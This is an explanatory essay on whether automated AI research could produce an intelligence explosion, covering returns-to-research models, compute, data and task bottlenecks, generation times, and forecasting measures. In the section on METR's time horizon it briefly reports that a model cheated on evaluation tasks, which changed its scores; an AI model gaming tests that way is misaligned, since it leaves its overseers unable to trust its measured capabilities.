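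Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much additional intelligence an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms. He calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

He illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the level of neutrons rose and then settled each time the physicists pulled a control rod out a little further. When *k* reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes and would have kept climbing if they hadn't shut the reactor down. It doubled this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If every neutron had emerged at once, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The speed of a feedback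 loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much each cycle adds to the next.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to separate three views about the returns, not to argue that AI will behave like uranium. If the equivalent of *k* is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many problems in computing require exponentially more work for each gain in performance, so millions of AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might achieve only a little more than one of them would. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world economy in which people already reinvest their discoveries. If it is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion.

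Yudkowsky supports the third view with an argument from human evolution. Natural selection didn't need exponentially more time to produce each major improvement in our ancestors' intelligence. An AI could also use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms, whereas people have never been able to use theirs to enlarge or speed up their brains. Yudkowsky admits that this version of the argument is greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about AI research, because natural selection and engineers look for improvements in very different ways, and what was easy for one may be hard for the other.

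In 2013 researchers had little other evidence. They now have more data on how fast AI improves and how many people work on it, and they have tried to estimate the returns to AI research directly.

### When progress accelerates

Most of these estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, which might mean its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. *E* is the amount of research labour. The equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

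The exponent λ measures how much additional labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles, because researchers duplicate work or wait for one another.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they improve it by the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

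Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

As long as people do the research, better software increases the bottom of this fraction but not the top, so progress slows unless companies keep hiring. Economists have found this pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has required far more researchers over time.

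Now suppose that AI does all of the research, and that the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software, so that *E* = *kA* for some constant *k* (which has nothing to do with the *k* in the reactor). Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement now makes the workforce larger but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If λ is greater than β, the larger workforce outweighs the added difficulty, and the growth rate rises as the software gets better. If β is greater, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate.

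Researchers usually express this with the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Fully automated research accelerates when *r* is above 1. This threshold corresponds to a *k* of 1 in the reactor.

The step from *A* to *E* is easiest to justify when "better software" means software that needs less computation to run. If a model needs half as much computation, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If better software instead lets the company train a more capable model, the researchers improve but their number stays the same. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this improvement is worth a proportional increase in numbers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates AI progress after full automation, also makes intellectual labour proportional to the level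 of the software.

Ord points out that a model of this kind really describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A company gets more and more workers from the same computers, but the workers need never become smarter. He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, because an AI could also use its research to increase its own intelligence and would presumably choose whichever mixture of the two worked best. That seems right if the assumptions about labour hold, but real progress could be slower than the model predicts if its equation overstates what millions of additional workers can do.

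### What past progress suggests about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress. When the growth rate is steady, labour must be increasing just fast enough to offset the increase in difficulty. The equation then implies that *A* doubles *r* times each time *E* doubles. For example, if the number of researchers in a field has doubled and algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled (two doublings), *r* is 2.

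In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error). They measure labour by counting the people who have published papers in each field. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true values could be below it.

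Researchers also use these estimates to reason about the size of an automated workforce, which depends most directly on how much computation it takes to *run* a model. But the data measure how much less computation researchers need to *train* one. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Each time the software doubles in quality, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the pace by 2^1.40, or about 2.64. But the next improvement is 2^1.01, or about 2.01, times as hard to find. Overall, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

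They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software currently takes to double training efficiency. The table shows how the process continues from there.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time since the start | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8 times |
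| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32 times |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16 months | 128 times |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17 months | 512 times |

After about 17 months, the software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This speedup applies only to progress in software. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If that is right, and the supply of computers stays fixed, software progress at ten times its recent pace would make overall AI progress about five times as fast as it has been, which would still be a dramatic change.

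The value of λ is harder to accept. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.64 times as fast, as though each new researcher made the others more productive. Ord takes λ to be at most 1, on the usual reasoning that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were exactly 1 and β stayed at 1.01, *r* would be just below 1 and progress would slow down very gradually.

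It may be fairer to hold the ratio *r* fixed, since it can be estimated most directly from past progress. With λ at 1 and *r* at its average value of about 1.39, β would be 0.72. Each doubling would then take about 82% as long as the last, and the pace would increase tenfold after about 23 months instead of 17. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ and β separately.

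The equation is also unlikely to hold for very large changes in the workforce. If a company replaced thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers, its workforce would grow about a thousandfold. With λ at 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting their example at today's pace. They acknowledge that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the models may not apply to enormous amounts of labour.

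This example, like the imaginary laboratory whose doublings kept getting shorter, has to break down eventually, since the software would otherwise become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 as software approaches its limits, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then. Their calculation is best read as showing that modest-looking returns could produce a very large acceleration within two years if nothing else slowed progress.

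How fast AI research could speed itself up depends heavily on how hard new ideas are to find. In a 1985 model that Ord describes, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who worked on making computers faster and who themselves ran on those computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the researchers would then work twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. There would be infinitely many doublings within four years. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement.

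### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

All of these calculations begin after AI has taken over the research completely. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. In effect, they follow a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency round the loop and ask whether it comes back as a further improvement of more than 1%. The answer depends on three factors, which they multiply together:

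- **How much better algorithms improve AI.** They measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
- **How much more research gets done when AI improves by one point.** Almost no direct evidence exists for this.
- **How much better algorithms become when researchers put in more effort.** They take this to be about 1, so that 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency.

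The first figure comes from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much for a model as doubling its training compute. The last figure is much the same quantity as *r*, except that "research effort" includes compute as well as labour. It comes from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of staff and chips at leading companies.

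From the two known factors, they can calculate how much each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. If each point made research 15% more productive, then 0.065 points would make it about 1% more productive. That would lead to another 1% gain in efficiency, and the loop would barely sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

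To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the beginning of the period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it made experienced programmers less productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

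On these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms produces a little under 0.6% more research effort. AI is helping to improve AI, but not by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and computers.

### How far to trust the 9%

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be an overestimate. In another survey, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

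AI can speed up individual tasks much more than it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose an engineer spends half of each project writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes five eighths as long, so the engineer finishes only 1.6 times as many projects. Counting lines of code can also overstate progress. The number of lines that each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but the number of good ideas in that code may have risen by less.

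The survey also doesn't exactly match the models in the calculation. Anthropic published the survey in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A better study would randomly assign research teams either a more or a less capable model, then compare how much research they completed.

These problems mostly suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the later points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. For instance, if each of the first eight points raised productivity by 4%, each of the last eight must have raised it by about 14% to reach the same total. The loop would then have been close to the threshold by the end, even though the average was well below it.

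Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions made by AI and human researchers during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that its researchers were relying on AI much more heavily, though the share could still be small if it began very small.

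The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the other two factors. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. A more recent estimate, covering all stages, is that efficiency improves tenfold each year. If research effort still only tripled, this would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster recently too, partly because companies run much more AI, and that would raise the threshold again. Another study estimates that efficiency in the first stage of training improves 2.5-fold each year for the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what researchers need to measure than for determining whether AI companies are above the threshold.

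It also leaves out other loops that could add to the main one. Researchers can use AI to find cheaper ways of running AI, which gives them more AI to use in later research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the total over the threshold even if the main one fell short. The second loop seems weak at present. In one experiment, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run.

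Money creates another feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which companies can spend on more chips and data to make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than improvements in software, but they consider it obviously already happening at individual companies. If an acceleration were too weak to sustain itself on a fixed number of computers, it might still continue for as long as companies could buy more.

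## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Research takes computing power, data and time as well as researchers, and AI may be unable to do some parts of it. Any of these limits could slow or stop progress even if the returns to research effort, *r*, stayed above 1. The calculations of an accelerating loop leave them out by assuming that a growing workforce of AI researchers never runs short of anything else.

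### Compute for experiments

A researcher with an idea for better training has to test it, for example by training one model with the change and another without it. This takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a thousandfold and the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

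How much a shortage of compute would slow progress depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Extra researchers might design better tests or discard bad ideas without testing them. Economists measure this trade-off with the "elasticity of substitution". If it is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of compute by adding researchers, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits what researchers can achieve, however many the company adds.

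Suppose researchers and compute have equal weight in the standard formula, and compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would do slightly less than twice as much research, and no number of researchers could do more than twice as much. If the elasticity is 2.58, a thousand times as many researchers would do about 330 times as much.

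Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the real elasticity from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that could easily use compute in place of workers would have shifted its spending towards compute, and these companies did. In the baseline model, the elasticity is 2.58.

Their alternative model counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that useful experiments have to grow with a company's largest models. If training a leading model takes ten times as much compute as before, so does a realistic test of an idea for it. Measured this way, the price of experiments rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use researchers instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative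 values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If the elasticity is below 1, better software can cause an explosion on a fixed number of computers only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

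Whitfill and Wu can't tell which model is right. The baseline model uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' AI models shouldn't have changed the result. The alternative relies on the rough assumption that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its compute on experiments implies a very different ratio, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. The data also include only 27 observations, all from companies whose researchers were human.

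Better evidence on how large experiments need to be would help settle this. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. If a company could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many. But in the alternative model, one such gain wouldn't be enough for an explosion, because the number of experiments would then be fixed at the higher level. AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

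Some discoveries also help large models much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. The remaining 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefits depend on how much compute a model uses. A company with a fixed number of computers might therefore discover improvements it couldn't fully use.

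Companies can buy more computers, but that takes time, money and other people's cooperation. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might grow too slowly to pay for ever larger investments in AI.

### Data and feedback

Language models have learned much from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can also write demonstrations for models to learn from, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills that no human has. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this by having models practise on problems that a computer can mark.

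Whether this works in other fields depends on how quickly and cheaply someone can check the results. If an AI rewrites a program to run faster, it can time the new version and try again within minutes. Testing a new drug means waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover, and the results may still be unclear. A thousand times as many AI biologists could propose a thousand times as many drugs without shortening that wait.

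AI research is unusually well suited to quick feedback, though not all of it is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new kinds of model, because the first takes far fewer resources to check. They also cite the view that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Better filtering of internet text seems to be a one-time gain. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, because AI could help design the practice problems.

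### An acceleration that stays narrow

AI research is easier to check than most work, so an acceleration might be limited to the "narrow" capabilities that help with AI research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether "broad" capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they keep benefiting from better algorithms.

Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to some measure of how well AI does ordinary work, the second adds 5, the third adds 2.5, and so on. Even if the doublings came faster and faster, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

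There is little sign of such a decline so far. Each doubling of training compute has added a similar amount to models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index across a very wide range of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues infer that better algorithms probably still help as much as before. But the index only tests work that someone can mark, so it might not show a slowdown in other kinds of work. Ord points out that current designs might fail at tasks with no clear way to rate the results, even with unlimited compute.

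A narrow acceleration could still change the world a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues suggest it might solve long-standing problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials while messier fields progressed slowly. The acceleration could also broaden. For example, an AI trying to improve its scores on research tests might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either would help with many other kinds of work.

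### Tasks that AI can't do

Even within AI research, AI may be unable to do some tasks. Suppose a project takes ten days, with nine spent on work AI can do and one on work only a person can do. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take a day, so research could become at most ten times as fast. Economists call this kind of limit the Baumol effect.

The limit is less strict if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. For example, a team with poor judgement about which ideas are promising could try more of them. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research that a fixed human staff could achieve with unlimited AI labour, compared with what they could do alone:

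maximum gain = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how much σ matters.

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Maximum gain if tasks can't replace one another (σ = 0) | Maximum gain if they partly can (σ = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 370 times |
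| 1% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

The value of 0.61 comes from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, so it may be wrong for AI research. With either value, progress eventually stops accelerating if AI never learns to do the remaining tasks. But the limit on the speed of progress rises as AI takes over more of those tasks, so the acceleration depends mainly on how fast AI takes them over.

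In Tadepalli's model, an explosion happens only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and the computing power needed to run it falls quickly enough. If AI only took over more tasks, a fixed number of computers would have to run AI workers for more tasks, so each task would get fewer workers.

To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as those in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After three doublings, less than 7% of the work that only people can do now would be left for them. Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and more compute for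 the rest. With a fixed number of computers, three doublings would therefore take about two years and four months instead of thirteen months.

Tadepalli then calculates a return for each requirement, which has to be above 1, as *r* does. The return for taking over tasks is 3.45. The return for getting cheaper to run is only 1.07, because efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while the number of research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Both figures are very uncertain. In a simulation that drew each input at random from a plausible range, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. The ranges only reflect how far published estimates disagree, so this doesn't mean an explosion has a 49% chance of happening. The cost of running AI was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, which suggests that tasks only people can do may be less of an obstacle than they seem.

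Tadepalli's model assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. But an experienced researcher might need only ten minutes to decide which research question is worth pursuing, and AI might still find that harder than a week of coding. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be one of the biggest obstacles.

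### When several industries speed one another up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks needn't prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In the paper's model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and the additional output pays for more research.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate on their own can accelerate together. For progress in software or chips to accelerate on its own, a 1% improvement has to raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of progress by 0.7% in software and 0.5% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.7% in chips and 0.5% in software. Neither could accelerate alone, but a 1% improvement in both would raise the pace of both by 1.2%, so together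 they would accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI had taken over all software research but had automated only 5% in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's growth became infinite.

This result suggests an explosion wouldn't require AI to take over much work outside software. But the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research, so it doesn't show that AI can do so. If a few important tasks in software research still needed people, the six-year figure wouldn't apply.

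### Growth spurts

AI progress might also speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think it likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others.

Suppose training a model takes 100 hours: 60 for a step that AI can improve and 40 for a step that it can't. Each time AI doubles the speed of the first step, the total falls, from 100 hours to 70, then 55, then 47.5. But it can never fall below 40 hours, however fast the first step becomes. Progress would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other step too.

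A spurt can also end because there is little left to improve. If software runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, it can become at most twice as efficient. Other methods have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go. The AI agents whose progress on training a small language model levelled off may have been close to such a limit, though more capable agents might have got further.

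### Time

Some parts of AI research take time no matter how many researchers work on them. For example, a company can't use what a model would learn in the third month of a training run until the third month. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again, or find methods that reach the same capability with less training. Nobody knows how much either would shorten the delay.

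Ord shows that these delays affect what kind of explosion is possible. Researchers have to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help with the next one. The time each round of this cycle takes is called the generation time. Many models instead treat progress as continuous, so that every tiny improvement starts helping with the next one immediately.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if two conditions hold. Generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains from those generations must add up to more than any fixed limit. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times add up to 24 months. If the *n*th generation instead takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to have a finite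 total. About 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years, a large but finite number.

If the time each generation takes doesn't shrink fast enough, larger gains per generation can't make up for it. An AI that became a million times better with every generation would still have made only a finite gain by any given date. If the times do shrink fast enough, even small gains can add up to infinity in a finite time, as long as the gains don't shrink too fast.

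In Solomonoff's model, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the computers become infinitely fast at the end of year 4. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to make and install the new chips. The table compares the two cases.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed if each doubling takes at least three months |
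|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years 6 months | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times |

With the three-month minimum, speed doubles five times by the end of year 4, a 32-fold gain instead of an infinite one. After that, it grows at a constant 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the start. Ord thinks a similar pattern is plausible for AI research in general. Growth would speed up as AI shortened the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and finally taper off as AI approached some limit.

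Growth can also keep speeding up without a singularity, even if the generation time never changes. Suppose an AI improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times better, compared with about 3 times if it had improved by 10% every month. This is faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity. Ord also points out that a steady pace could be dangerous if it were fast enough. An AI working at ten times the speed of human researchers would make a decade of progress every year.

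### General objections to an explosion

Because of these obstacles, some critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. One example is science, where discoveries help researchers make new ones. He judges scientific progress to be roughly linear, even though the effort people put into it has grown exponentially, and he attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad similarly argues that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits hinder sustained acceleration, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in performance.

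Newer estimates support the claim that ideas get harder to find, but this may not be enough to prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* are all above 1, which suggests that a workforce that grew with each discovery might outpace the rising difficulty, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. The comparison with science is also weaker because cheaper AI means more AI researchers, while scientific discoveries don't directly create more scientists.

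The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, mainly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If they do, Chollet and Thorstad may be right to doubt that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's point about linear improvements depends on how one measures performance. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The same programs have therefore improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one. An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better AI does research, which chess ratings don't measure.

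Ord agrees with Thorstad that growth would meet a limit, and thinks the limit could be well below perfect reasoning, perhaps because the available data left out much of what an AI needed to learn. But an AI could improve enormously before reaching such a limit, so the limit is a better argument against a singularity than against years of progress in a few months.

Chollet also objects that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and depends heavily on its surroundings. This fits well with the possibility that AI research accelerates while other abilities lag behind. In a 2019 paper that Ord discusses, Chollet argues that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. By that standard, an AI that became extremely good at AI research through a vast amount of practice might be no more intelligent than before, but it could still make AI research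 much faster.

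## Why the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to forecast

Any of these obstacles might prevent an intelligence explosion, but even if none does, nobody can say when one would begin. People disagree about what would count as the start, and forecasters often predict different events. The measures people watch have serious faults, and AI companies keep many of the most useful figures private. Small changes in the estimates can move the predicted date by years.

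### No agreed starting point

Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. In their example, progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months, and the start date depends on the definition. Someone could reasonably choose the first day after full automation, when progress begins to speed up, or month 17. An economist who reserves the term for infinite growth would choose about month 19.

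Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In the interviews, they defined an explosion differently, as a process that sustains itself without people and results in "exponential growth in AI capabilities". But algorithmic efficiency has been growing exponentially for years, so exponential growth alone can't mark the start of an explosion. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, thought that any precise line would have this kind of problem. A score on a coding test is easy to check, but an AI could reach it without causing an explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people worry about, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

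A visible acceleration wouldn't prove that an intelligence explosion had begun, either. Chan and colleagues report that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. This could be the beginning of an explosion, or a temporary speedup that will end once AI has improved the parts of research it is good at. Companies were also hiring people and buying chips meanwhile, so nobody can tell whether the acceleration would have continued without the added people and chips. To observe a self-sustaining acceleration directly, a company would have to stop adding staff and computers, which would put it behind its competitors.

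The usual estimate of the feedback loop's strength also becomes unreliable once progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method is exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a return of 1, and research effort then starts growing tenfold each year because companies run far more AI. Efficiency growth takes time to respond, so the estimate at first falls to about half, even though the true return hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues leave measuring the return when growth isn't steady to future work.

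### What the published measures leave out

AI companies publish some of the most closely watched figures, such as the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google. These figures show how far engineers have adopted AI, but writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's figure also can't rise by more than 20 points, so it will soon stop moving no matter how fast research goes.

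A more relevant measure is the share of research that Claude "leads", which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, as it notes in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Even if the ratings are right, they support very different forecasts. If the share keeps rising by five points a month, it will reach 100% about 15 months after August, near the end of 2027. If it keeps multiplying at the same rate, it will get there in about two months. If the remaining research is harder than what AI has already taken over, the share might level off well below 100%.

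OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition and also measured whether it had met it. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An intern also needs somebody to define its tasks, so OpenAI's claim is little help in predicting how soon AI could choose its own research questions.

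METR is independent of the companies, but its time-horizon measure is becoming hard to use. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are about four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the average pace since 2023. METR had warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

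Extrapolating from these figures adds further uncertainty. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Starting from 11.3 hours in June 2026, a doubling every three months would give about 2,900 hours by June 2028, or 17 months of full-time work. A doubling every seven months, as in the earlier years, would give only about 120 hours, or three weeks.

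A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues proposed a time horizon of 40 hours as a milestone, because people could use the trend to "put it on a calendar". GPT-5.6 Sol is still well short of that milestone by the lowest of METR's three figures, but has already passed it by the other two.

### A test of open-ended research

Most tests of how well AI can do AI research give the AI a number to improve, such as the time needed to train a small model, and a program scores the result. But researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach.

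Some developers have tried to test these skills by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, and a few of the papers have been accepted. Acceptance is weak evidence, because conference reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

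*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried a different method. It took the research questions from two papers human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so an AI couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and access to powerful processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

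They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

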